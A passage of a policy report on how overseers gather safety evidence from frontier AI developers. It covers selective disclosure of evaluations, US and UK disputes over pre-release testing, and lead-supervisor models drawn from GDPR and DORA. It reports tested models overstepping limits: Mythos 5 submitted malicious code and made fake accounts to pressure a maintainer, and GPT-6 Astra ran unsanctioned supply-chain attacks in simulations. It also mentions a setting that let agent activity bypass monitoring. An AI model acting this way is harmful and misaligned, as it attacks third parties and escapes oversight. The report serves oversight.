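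The first main result is that the principals' combined rewards bring about whatever the agent ends up doing at the lowest possible cost, because otherwise one principal could save money by rearranging its own offer. The second is that the agent often does something other than what the principals would have chosen together. Under certain conditions, it makes too little effort. With six principals, each one counts only a sixth of the joint benefit of greater effort, but the full cost of encouraging it.

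In AI oversight, the hidden effort could be how hard a developer looks for problems in its own model. Suppose a more thorough search would be worth 10 units to each of six overseers, and getting the developer to do it would take 30 units of staff time and bargaining. The search would be worthwhile for the group, which would gain 60, but no overseer would spend 30 alone to gain 10, and each might hope that another would insist on it.

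Several of the model's assumptions fit this situation, since the overseers have different mandates, act largely independently and can't watch the developer's staff at work. Others fit badly, because all the principals in the model see the same outcome and can offer whatever rewards or penalties they like. In practice, two overseers may see different results, AISI can't penalise anyone, and the state laws cap their penalties. The theory gives a reason to expect too little pressure on developers, but overseers can't use it to work out how large the shortfall is.

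Bernheim and Whinston also show that the principals can restore the cooperative outcome by acting through a single intermediary. This works only if they stop dealing with the agent directly, but state attorneys general are unlikely to give up their own enforcement powers. More modestly, the overseers could agree on one demanding request, such as one for the test log, and all make it in the same words.

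### Six practical forms

Whether a high or low score is favourable depends on the test. A developer that wants to look safe prefers a low score for its model's hacking ability and a high score for how well its safeguards resist attack. The table gives the usual signs of selective disclosure and a remedy for each. Every sign can have an innocent explanation, so the developer should be asked about it before being accused of selective disclosure.

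| Form | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable test settings | A low capability score from one attempt, without tools, or with safeguards on | The overseer sets the elicitation, or asks for scores at several settings |
| Narrow scope | A risk area or test that appeared in the last report has gone | A fixed list of areas, with a written reason for every omission |
| Weaker model version | The tested build has no identifier, or is much older than the released one | Build identifiers on every result, and a short retest of the released build |
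| Late access | Evaluators receive the model days before a fixed release date | An agreed start date and minimum period, with the actual time stated in the report |
| Friendly evaluator | The same firm every time, with the developer paying it and approving its report | Someone other than the developer chooses at least one evaluator |
| Confidentiality terms | An evaluator can't tell a regulator what it found, or what the developer refused it | A standard clause that lets evaluators speak to named overseers |

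A test log would expose much of the first three, because an overseer could see the settings, subjects and versions that the developer left out. A log does little about late access or a friendly evaluator, because these prevent unfavourable evidence from being produced. An evaluator with four days may not reach the expert probing that would have found a problem, and can then truthfully report that it found none.

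Confidentiality terms need care because they can undo the other remedies. The European Commission can ask a provider for an outside evaluator's findings, but it first has to know that the evaluation took place. Contracts should at least allow evaluators to tell overseers that they tested a model, when they tested it, which version they had and whether the developer refused any request, since none of this reveals a trade secret.

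It also helps if evaluators write the questions. METR sent Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI a detailed questionnaire about capabilities, internal use of AI and monitoring. According to Charnock and colleagues, the answers contained information missing from the companies' public documents. An evasive answer is also easier to spot when four companies answer the same questions.

### Documented cases from 2025 and 2026

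The best-documented case of selective disclosure concerns performance rankings, not safety. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined two million of these comparisons and found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. It identified 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. It also found no guarantee that the publicly ranked version was the one customers could use.

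If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance and follow a bell curve, the highest score will be about two standard deviations above the true level on average. Singh and colleagues confirmed with simulations and their own test entries that choosing the best score inflates ratings. A developer could do the same with a safety test by running it on many versions and reporting the most reassuring score.

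There is good evidence that the private testing took place and affected scores, but Meta's motives are less clear. Companies have good reasons to test several versions before they choose one to release, and the site permitted it. The researchers disclose that several of them work for Cohere, a competitor with its own models on the site, and that they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in fewer contests. The researchers mainly recommend publishing every score permanently once a company submits a model, which would suit safety tests too. They also suggest a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time.

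*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, far short of the EU code's twenty business days. This short access is not evidence that Anthropic was trying to hide a result.

Two investigations in 2026 went further by using embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work in the developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and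 the incident was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues report these limits, but their account doesn't show that OpenAI withheld evidence because it was unfavourable.

The Anthropic assessment also shows that missing evidence doesn't always mean concealment. METR found that changing one setting could relabel an agent's activity so that it bypassed monitoring entirely. Anthropic hadn't known about the vulnerabilities METR found, so an overseer relying on Anthropic's evidence file would have missed them even if Anthropic had disclosed everything it knew.

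The Midas Project's accusation against OpenAI and California's lawsuit against the company are still allegations. Both accusers are arguing a case, so an overseer should check the underlying documents before treating either claim as established.

None of these cases shows a developer giving an overseer good safety results while hiding bad ones. This is only weak reassurance, because successful concealment would leave little public trace and no overseer has a full log to check.

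### Legitimate reasons to tell some people less

At the 2024 Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised public transparency about their safety work, except where it would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit. They also promised to share more detail with trusted bodies, including their home governments. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests that a company could announce that its data centre is secure enough to meet its commitments, and tell only governments which security level it has reached and what measures it uses. Belfield also suggests announcing before training which outside evaluators will test the model, with what resources and for how long. Anyone could later compare the plan with what happened, which would make late access or a sudden change of evaluator easier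 to notice.

Protecting trade secrets is a legitimate reason for a developer to withhold information. In their paper on external access, Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators who see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out details of its design. An evaluator that works for several developers could also carry knowledge from one to another. Security is another reason, since someone who knows exactly how a safeguard detects dangerous requests can more easily get around it.

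Some findings are dangerous to publish. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Ding recounts that the company published a summary of the model's abilities but shared details of unpatched flaws only through a coordinated process that gave defenders time to fix them. The public and the defenders received different information, but few people would call that misleading.

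The promise to home governments is harder to apply. Most frontier developers are American, so the promise could justify telling CAISI more than the AI Office, even though European law entitles the Commission to detailed evidence. A developer may also withhold access because a government asks it to. In either case, the overseer that receives less should at least learn that information is missing and who decided to withhold it.

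A genuine cost of disclosure changes what people can infer from silence. In the standard model that Smith describes, disclosing a result costs the company an amount *c*, so it withholds results below a cut-off *T*, where *T* − *c* equals the average of the withheld results. If results are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that average is *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*. With a cost of 0.1, the company withholds the worst 20% of its results, even though everyone knows it has them. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that small costs need not have this effect. Unravelling fails only if some companies would rather let people assume the worst than pay to disclose.

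Overseers can reduce these burdens, which leaves developers less excuse for withholding information. They can read sensitive material on the developer's computers at its offices, examine a random sample of transcripts, or agree on what their staff may take away. For embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer have only a narrow right to redact the published report. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affected the conclusions. The developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing a request for information.

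Agreeing the confidentiality rules before anyone runs the tests is the simplest way to tell whether a developer has a real reason to withhold information or just a convenient one. For example, a developer might decide in January never to publish the protocol for its biological weapons test, and then give AISI and the AI Office the full results in March, whatever they are. If it published the protocol last year, when the model scored low, but this year says the same protocol is too dangerous to share, the overseer should ask for this year's score.

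## Deciding which government tests a model first

Developers sometimes withhold a model from one overseer because another has asked them to. In September 2026, news outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US officials had tested them. The US government reportedly dropped the request in October, but no agreement published since then settles which government should test a new model first, or whether both could test it at once.

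### Executive Order 14409

Until the summer of 2026, US testing relied mainly on voluntary agreements between developers and the Commerce Department's centre, then called CAISI. By May, the centre had signed up Google, Microsoft and xAI and had updated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that gave the leading role to security agencies. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told them to design a voluntary review within sixty days. It works like this:

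1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". Agencies measure the model's cyber skills with classified benchmarks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US intelligence agency responsible for intercepting communications and protecting classified networks, decides whether it crosses the threshold.
2. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
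3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners' early access is meant to help secure critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when trusted partners receive the model, which may be weeks before the public does. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for this period.

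The benchmarks test only cyber skills, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not count as covered. The order does not mention foreign governments or define a trusted partner. It puts AISI second if AISI counts as a trusted partner, and otherwise gives it no place.

The NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert could catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors, and that the US standards agency, NIST, publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres take no money from developers and already have secure facilities. But many work under contract for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less clearly independent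 of the agency they were checking than of the developers.

In August, officials met technology companies to finalise the process. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), the process would apply only to models whose developers keep tight control of them, and it was unclear whether the White House would publish the details. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026).

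#### How voluntary the requests are

The order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, but the government has other ways to put pressure on a developer. In June, Anthropic withdrew its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after the administration placed an export control order on the company. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reports that the White House then asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners, and that OpenAI agreed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this was not the company's "preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

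The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that both companies came to need government approval for their lists of early-access partners. The White House called participation voluntary, but people who spoke to CNBC disagreed. A developer should therefore record a White House request as voluntary in its register and note any export control order that could follow a refusal.

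### The dispute over AISI's access

AISI had access to Mythos 5 in July 2026. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, with internet access and some safety filters off. In ten runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm and published an account on 4 August.

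Anthropic released the next version on 1 September in two forms, described in its *System Card* (2026). Claude Fable 5.1 was for general use. Claude Mythos 5.1 was the same model with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, available only to vetted users. METR tested the model before release, but AISI did not. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report, describes this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out, although similar American organisations had access. Once Fable 5.1 was on sale, AISI could presumably use it as any other customer could, with the stricter safeguards.

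Anthropic's decision to exclude AISI from pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1 caused concern among British officials and inside AISI, according to people quoted second-hand in Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). It came four weeks after AISI published embarrassing findings about the previous model, so it was natural to ask whether the two were connected. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that Anthropic had neither explained the exclusion nor linked it to those findings.

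A different explanation appeared on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to hold new models back from AISI until the US had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior US official who said this was the policy for "every new frontier model". Anthropic's announcement of Mythos 5.1 had also mentioned working with the US government to extend access to international partners. US policy is therefore the likelier reason for the exclusion, though Anthropic declined to comment. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request also covered models the two companies had launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

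Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, publicly acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model. AISI did evaluate another recent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and published the results on 28 September. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The publication date doesn't show whether AISI had access to the model before its release.

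On 11 October, the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters' questions, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The next day, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI would keep its early access. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but also as warning that a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

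The public evidence that access has resumed is mainly that assurance. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which AISI published on 23 October, examines why Mythos 5 behaved as it did, and Anthropic analysed this independently. But Mythos 5 is older than the model Anthropic withheld, and no public report appears to name a new model that AISI has tested before release since the reversal. AISI could remove the doubt by publishing when it received each new model, which version it received and the state of the model's safeguards.

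### CAISSI's new name and reporting line

That autumn, the American testing centre changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). AISI was using the new name by 12 October, when it called the centre a partner in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

The centre's independence came into greater doubt in November, when two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The article, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also describes a weak institution. A director appointed in April lost the job within days, the replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of the centre's parent institute was filling in. CAISSI had stopped publishing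 its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

The two former officials spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding. Some people think closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics worry that political staff could soften its findings to please the technology industry.

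A country that waits for the US to finish testing a model will want to know what the US found. If CAISI sends AISI a reassuring summary, AISI can't easily tell whether the scientists who ran the tests would have written it the same way. The White House might also have a reason to exaggerate a danger, since an alarming result would help justify keeping a model from foreigners. AISI should ask for the raw results and the name of the scientist responsible, and find out whether anyone outside CAISI edited the summary. If the result came from the NSA's classified benchmarks, AISI may get none of this information.

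Given the budgets, the first review may also not be the most thorough. CAISI, the small American centre, could test a model for risks from biological weapons or loss of control before the larger British centre does. The NSA has far greater resources than CAISI, but its role under the order concerns cyber skills.

### One after another, in parallel or jointly

Two governments can test a model one after another, separately at the same time, or jointly with a shared plan, as AISI and its American counterpart did in late 2024. The illustrative calendar below assumes that a model is ready on 1 March 2027, the US review takes the full 30 days, and AISI needs 14 days.

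| Order of testing | US review | AISI test | Earliest release | Days of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 1–30 March | 31 March–13 April | 14 April | 44 |
| In parallel | 1–30 March | 1–14 March | 31 March | 30 |
| In parallel, with a head start | 1–30 March | 17–30 March | 31 March | 30 |
| Jointly | 1–30 March | 1–30 March | 31 March | 30, if the teams have already agreed a plan |

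If the home government's review takes *a* days and the other government's test takes *b* days, where *b* is less than *a*, the home government can start up to *a* − *b* days earlier without delaying the release. In this example, US officials could test the model for 16 days before the other government starts.

If the public receives the model three weeks after trusted partners do, AISI could test it during those weeks without delaying the public release. But that would not help with a model such as Mythos 5.1, which goes only to vetted users, because they would already be using it during the tests.

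When a developer has fixed its release date, every delay shortens the second tester's time. If the developer allows 40 days and the US takes 30, AISI has ten days instead of 14. If the model is also ready a week late, AISI has three. AISI would then look careless or slow only because it tested second.

The order also affects how soon the developer learns about a problem. Suppose the model has a flaw that only AISI's methods would reveal, and AISI finds it on the seventh day of testing. If the tests run in parallel, the developer learns of the flaw on 7 March. If AISI goes second, the developer learns of it on 6 April, when trusted partners may have had the model for a week.

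The one advantage of testing second is that AISI would see the model after the developer had fixed whatever US officials found. If both teams tested at the same time, a fix halfway through could force them to repeat some of their work, and both might spend a week finding the same problem. This extra work is acceptable when a model is near a dangerous threshold.

A joint test uses fewer staff than two separate ones and gives the developer a single set of questions. It also makes the teams more likely to miss the same problems, because they agree on their methods before starting.

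### What parallel access requires

- **Secure testing in both places.** After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It resumed most of its testing about two months later, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designs them. Several of its teams worked on this with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A tester in the middle of such repairs can't start on the same day as its counterpart.
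- **Enough people at the developer.** Two teams will need accounts, computing power and answers from the same few engineers at once. One shared briefing and a common list of answers to technical questions would reduce the load.
- **A fixed model version.** Both teams should test the same build. If the developer changes it, each team needs to know on the same day what changed.
- **One route for reporting software flaws.** Both teams may find the same weakness in a widely used program. Executive Order 14409 sets up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for such flaws and the distribution of patches. AISI would need an agreed way to send it findings.
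- **Cleared staff.** The NSA's benchmarks are classified, so AISI's staff would need the right clearances and US permission to see them. Otherwise the two teams must use different tests, which at least makes shared mistakes less likely.

Parallel testing need not expose a model to more people than testing in sequence. Two teams receive the model either way, and each could leak it or lose control of an agent. The order only changes when the second team receives it. A government that objects to AISI's security should ask for better controls before AISI tests the model at all, because a 30-day wait would not improve that security.

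### Whether the home government should go first

US officials mainly argue that they should go first because they need time to protect their own systems. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gives this as the aim of the request. A model that finds unknown flaws in common software is dangerous to anyone who has not patched them. The executive order directs agencies to help protect hospitals, local banks and utilities as well as federal networks. Going first would also help keep the flaws secret, because each extra team that holds a list of unpatched flaws gives spies another place where they could steal it.

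This justifies a head start lasting as long as urgent patching takes, but not a full 30 days for every model, especially one whose cyber skills are no better than its predecessor's. British hospitals and banks also use much of the same software, so making AISI wait may delay their protection. Narayan said two British pilot projects using frontier AI had already found more than 1,000 possible weak spots. The US official's other reason, that the developers are American companies, explains why Washington has influence over them but doesn't make anyone safer.

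The main drawback of a long exclusive review is the loss of an independent check. If AISI is left with no time to test, the world depends on American testers whose benchmarks are classified and whose civilian centre no longer publishes results. That could mean losing work like AISI's testing of Mythos 5. The testing itself had serious safety failures, but it revealed behaviour that the public would otherwise not have known about, and AISI published its findings.

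Allies may also stop relying on voluntary access. IT Pro reported fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers. After losing access once, the British government has more reason to seek legal powers over developers, which would add another set of compulsory requests to the register. Other governments could require developers to give them access as a condition of sale. Neither has happened, but both would be harder to coordinate than the arrangement the White House interrupted.

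A reasonable compromise would give the home government a short head start for patching and guarantee the other government a minimum number of days to test before release. The developer would give both governments the same build. If the home government wanted more time, it would tell the other government why and name a new date. Developers could write these terms into their testing agreements now, though a US export control order could override them.

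Such a delay could become a legal conflict if the AI Office demanded access. The Office can compel access to a model on the EU market, so a White House request would not excuse a developer that refused. If a US export control order barred foreigners from the same model, the developer might be unable to obey both governments. A developer that receives such an order should tell the AI Office promptly, as far as US law allows, and ask US officials for permission to admit European inspectors.

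## Appointing a lead supervisor

The dispute over AISI's access arose partly because there was no rule for which government would test a model first. Overseers can settle such questions in advance by appointing a lead supervisor, one authority that deals with a company on behalf of the others and shares what it learns with them.

A lead could save a developer a lot of work. In the earlier example of six overseers, a lead that asked the common questions once and passed on the answers would cut the developer's total from 1,560 hours to 1,200, with no extra legal review for repeat answers. But the other five overseers would depend on the lead to ask good questions in time.

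### What the overseers have to agree

A lead supervisor can gather evidence for the group, make decisions for it, or both. Gathering evidence is much easier to share, because a state attorney general who accepts documents that someone else collected can still decide alone whether to sue. Shared decisions need a law that authorizes them, and the AI Office, AISI and California's officials answer to different legislatures. A lead for all of them could therefore only gather evidence, unless their governments signed a treaty.

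There are several ways to choose the lead:

- **Place of establishment.** The authority where the company has its main office leads. This is easy to apply, but the company can change its lead by moving, and one small country may end up with most of the large companies.
- **Expertise.** The most capable body leads. AISI might lead on cyber tests, for example. The overseers would have to agree on who is best, and the answer could differ for biology.
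- **Statute.** A law names the lead. This ends the argument and gives the company no choice, but a legislature may take years to replace a lead that does badly.

The other overseers need some rights against the lead. They should be able to add questions to its requests, and the lead should have to ask each question or explain its refusal by a deadline. If the lead also reaches conclusions for the group, the others need to see a draft and have time to object. They also need a way to settle disagreements, whether by a vote, a senior official or a court. For a simple request for documents, the overseers could agree that the lead will ask any question one of them wants asked, unless the developer has already answered it. Answering an unnecessary question takes a few hours, which is less time than the overseers would spend arguing about whether to ask it.

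### The one-stop shop in data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, contains the best-known system of this kind. A company that handles personal data across the EU deals mainly with one national authority, under an arrangement known as the one-stop shop. A case goes through six steps:

1. **Finding the lead.** The authority in the country of the company's main EU establishment leads. That usually means its central administration, unless another EU office makes the decisions about personal data and has the power to carry them out.
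2. **Investigation.** The lead collects the evidence. Other authorities whose residents are affected can forward complaints, exchange information with the lead and take part in joint operations.
3. **Draft decision.** The lead sends the others a draft. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection", which must explain the risk that the draft would create.
4. **Revision or referral.** If the lead accepts an objection, it circulates a new draft and the others have two weeks to respond. If it rejects one, it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, where every national authority has a seat.
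5. **Binding decision.** The board has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, or two months in a complex case. If it fails, it has two more weeks to decide by a simple majority, and the chair breaks a tie.
6. **Final decision.** The lead adopts a final decision that follows the board's ruling, within a month of receiving it.

An authority that sees an urgent need to protect people can also act alone on its own territory for up to three months.

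#### Tougher penalties, after long delays

The Irish Data Protection Commission is the lead supervisor for Meta, Google, Apple, TikTok and several other large companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its case against WhatsApp, which Meta owns, went through every step. The commission opened the investigation in December 2018 and circulated a draft two years later, proposing a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight other authorities objected. The board ruled in July 2021, and in September the commission announced a fine of €225 million.

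The objections therefore had an effect, and they were not the main cause of delay in this case. The lead took about 24 months to produce a draft, while the dispute and final decision took just over eight. The GDPR set deadlines for nearly every step after the draft but none for producing it. Other cases took even longer. Campaigners complained about Facebook and Instagram on the day the GDPR took effect, and the commission announced its decisions in January 2023, more than four and a half years later.

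In 2021, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. The figure doesn't separate long-running cases from new ones, so cases with known dates are better evidence of delay.

The authorities also disagreed about who controls an investigation. In the Facebook and Instagram cases, the board told the Irish commission to investigate additional matters. The commission went to court, arguing that the board had no power to order this, and lost in January 2025. Rules for a lead supervisor should state whether the other supervisors can widen an investigation as well as object to its result.

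The EU has since tried to fix the delays with Regulation 2025/2518, which applies from April 2027. The lead will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, and up to 12 more in the most complex cases. It will also have to send the other authorities an early summary of the main issues, so that they can dispute the scope of a case before the lead has spent two years investigating it.

Even 15 months would be too long for most questions about a frontier model. In 2026, Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 within a few months. AI overseers could copy the order of the steps, but they would need deadlines of days or weeks.

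### The Lead Overseer for banks' technology suppliers

Banks across Europe rent computing from the same few companies, and a failure at one company could disrupt many banks at once. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, gives each critical supplier a Lead Overseer. The lead is the EU's agency for banking, its agency for insurance and pensions, or its agency for financial markets.

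The suppliers have little influence over which agency leads. The three agencies first decide together which suppliers are critical. They then add up the assets of each supplier's financial customers, and the agency responsible for the type of customer with the largest share of those assets leads. If a cloud company's customers were banks with €6 trillion in assets, insurers with €3 trillion and investment funds with €1 trillion, the banking agency would lead, even if the company moved its head office.

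The Lead Overseer draws up a yearly plan for each supplier, and the supplier can comment on it. The Lead Overseer can demand information and carry out inspections, using a team that includes staff from national supervisors. A supplier that doesn't cooperate can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. After an inspection, the Lead Overseer consults a forum of the other authorities and issues recommendations. The supplier has 60 days to accept them or explain why it won't.

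However, the lead can't order the supplier to fix anything. National supervisors have the stronger sanction. As a last resort, they can require banks to suspend or end their use of the supplier, without repeating the inspection first. In the meantime, they can take measures against the supplier itself only with the lead's agreement, so that the supplier does not receive different demands from each country.

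This division suits AI overseers in different countries better than the GDPR's, because it doesn't require anyone to accept a foreign authority's decision. One body could collect the evidence, and the AI Office, California and the others could each use their own sanctions. Its weakness is that a supplier may ignore a recommendation if it doubts that national supervisors would force banks to stop using it. There is little evidence yet on whether that happens, because the agencies named the first 19 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, only in November 2025.

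### The AI Office as lead within the EU

The EU named a single lead supervisor for AI models by statute instead of following the GDPR's approach. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the legislature's reasons for changing the AI Act in 2026, confirms that Article 88 gives the European Commission exclusive competence over general-purpose models. The Commission acts through its AI Office. OpenAI therefore has the same supervisor for its models whether its European headquarters is in Dublin or Paris, and it doesn't have to answer questions from 27 national authorities about how it tested those models.

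The law distinguishes a model from an "AI system", which is a product built on a model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on a GPT model. Many more companies make systems than models, and national authorities supervise most systems.

#### Wider powers after the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, Regulation 2026/1744, also moved supervision of some AI systems to the AI Office. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). The AI Office now has exclusive competence over a system if the company that developed it, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. It also supervises AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

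National authorities keep several areas where a specialist supervisor already exists. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), would divide some typical products as follows:

| Product | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A developer's own chatbot, built on its own model | AI Office |
| An assistant built into a very large online platform | AI Office |
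| A job-screening tool that another company builds on the developer's model | National authority |
| A developer's own system that controls safety in an electricity grid | National authority |
| A developer's own system inside a medical device | National authority |
| A credit-scoring system that a bank builds on its own model | National financial supervisor |
| A developer's own system that helps judges apply the law | National authority |

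The law's exception for banks, police and border agencies covers only systems that those bodies provide. CADE describes it more broadly, as covering systems used in those fields. If OpenAI sells its own chatbot to a bank, the AI Office supervises OpenAI. The national authority still supervises the bank's use of the chatbot, because the AI Office has exclusive competence over users only if they belong to the provider's group.

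#### How national authorities get information

Suppose a French company sells a job-screening tool built on a large American model, and the French authority suspects that the tool discriminates against older applicants. It can inspect the French company, but the explanation may lie in how the American developer trained or tested the model. Article 75(3) gives the authority a way to find out:

1. It makes "all appropriate efforts" to get the information itself.
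2. If it can't finish its investigation without the information, it sends the AI Office a reasoned request.
3. The AI Office obtains the information if it doesn't already have it.
4. Within 30 days, it sends the French authority whatever it considers relevant.

If the AI Office already has the answer on file, the developer has nothing to do. Otherwise, the AI Office has to get it from the developer within the same 30 days. The main weakness is the fourth step, where the AI Office judges relevance without having investigated the tool. The French authority should name the exact documents and test results it wants, so that it can see what is missing from the reply. This route covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Most duties on job-screening tools and similar systems start on 2 December 2027, so authorities have a year to prepare a standard form.

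A different procedure applies if a national authority suspects that a developer's own chatbot breaks the law. The authority can ask the AI Office to act, setting out the facts and the rules it thinks the company has broken. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, either announcing that it will use its powers or explaining why it won't. Four months is slow for this kind of product, because its underlying model may change twice in that time.

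The AI Office must also share some information without being asked. Providers of high-risk systems under its supervision report serious incidents to it alone, and it forwards the relevant details to the authority in the provider's country. It also sends that authority copies of its information requests. Before it restricts or recalls a system, it must notify the national authorities concerned.

#### Where the arrangement stops

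The law gives national authorities no equivalent of the GDPR's binding vote. A country that thinks the AI Office is too lenient with a developer can ask the office to act, and can read its reasons if it refuses, but can't join with other countries to overrule it. This makes decisions faster, but it also means nobody could correct a decision like the first draft in the WhatsApp case.

The developer will still receive requests from other public bodies. Data protection authorities keep their own powers, so OpenAI's lead supervisor is the AI Office for AI safety and the Irish commission for personal data. Bodies that protect fundamental rights now request AI Act documents through the national authority, but according to the recitals, they can still question a company directly under other laws.

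Even within the Commission, officials who enforce the AI Act need the company's consent to share the evidence they obtain with colleagues for use in cases under the EU's rules for online platforms. A developer that refuses may have to answer both teams separately. It would usually be better off agreeing, unless the two sets of rules create different legal risks for it.

Article 78 allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with non-EU "regulatory authorities" that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. AISI tests models but is not a regulator, so the Commission and the British government would need to establish whether it qualifies.

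| | Data protection | Banks' technology suppliers | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the EU chooses the lead | Main establishment | Type of customer with the most assets | Statute |
| What the lead decides | The case, subject to objections | Recommendations | The case |
| What others can do | Object to a draft decision | Advise, join inspections, act against banks | Request information or action |
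| Who settles a dispute | Board of all the authorities | The lead, after consulting the others | The Commission, subject to the courts |

### Proposals for an American or international lead

The US has no equivalent of the AI Office. In June and July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each proposed a body to take the lead. A new body reduces duplication only if the existing overseers give up some of their responsibilities, so what they would keep matters as much as who would lead.

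In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. He calls for compulsory testing by the agency or by private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk.

The detailed plan from Anthropic (2026) would leave the states with more power than rival plans would. Under the plan, Congress would displace state law only if it passed a federal law at least as strong as the plan, and only for the functions that law covers, such as catastrophic-risk testing. States would keep their rules on other subjects, and people could still sue. Complying with the federal rules would not automatically protect a developer under state law. A safety test could therefore have one lead supervisor while several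 states still asked about its consequences.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, prefers a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The brokers fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggests that developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to enter the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

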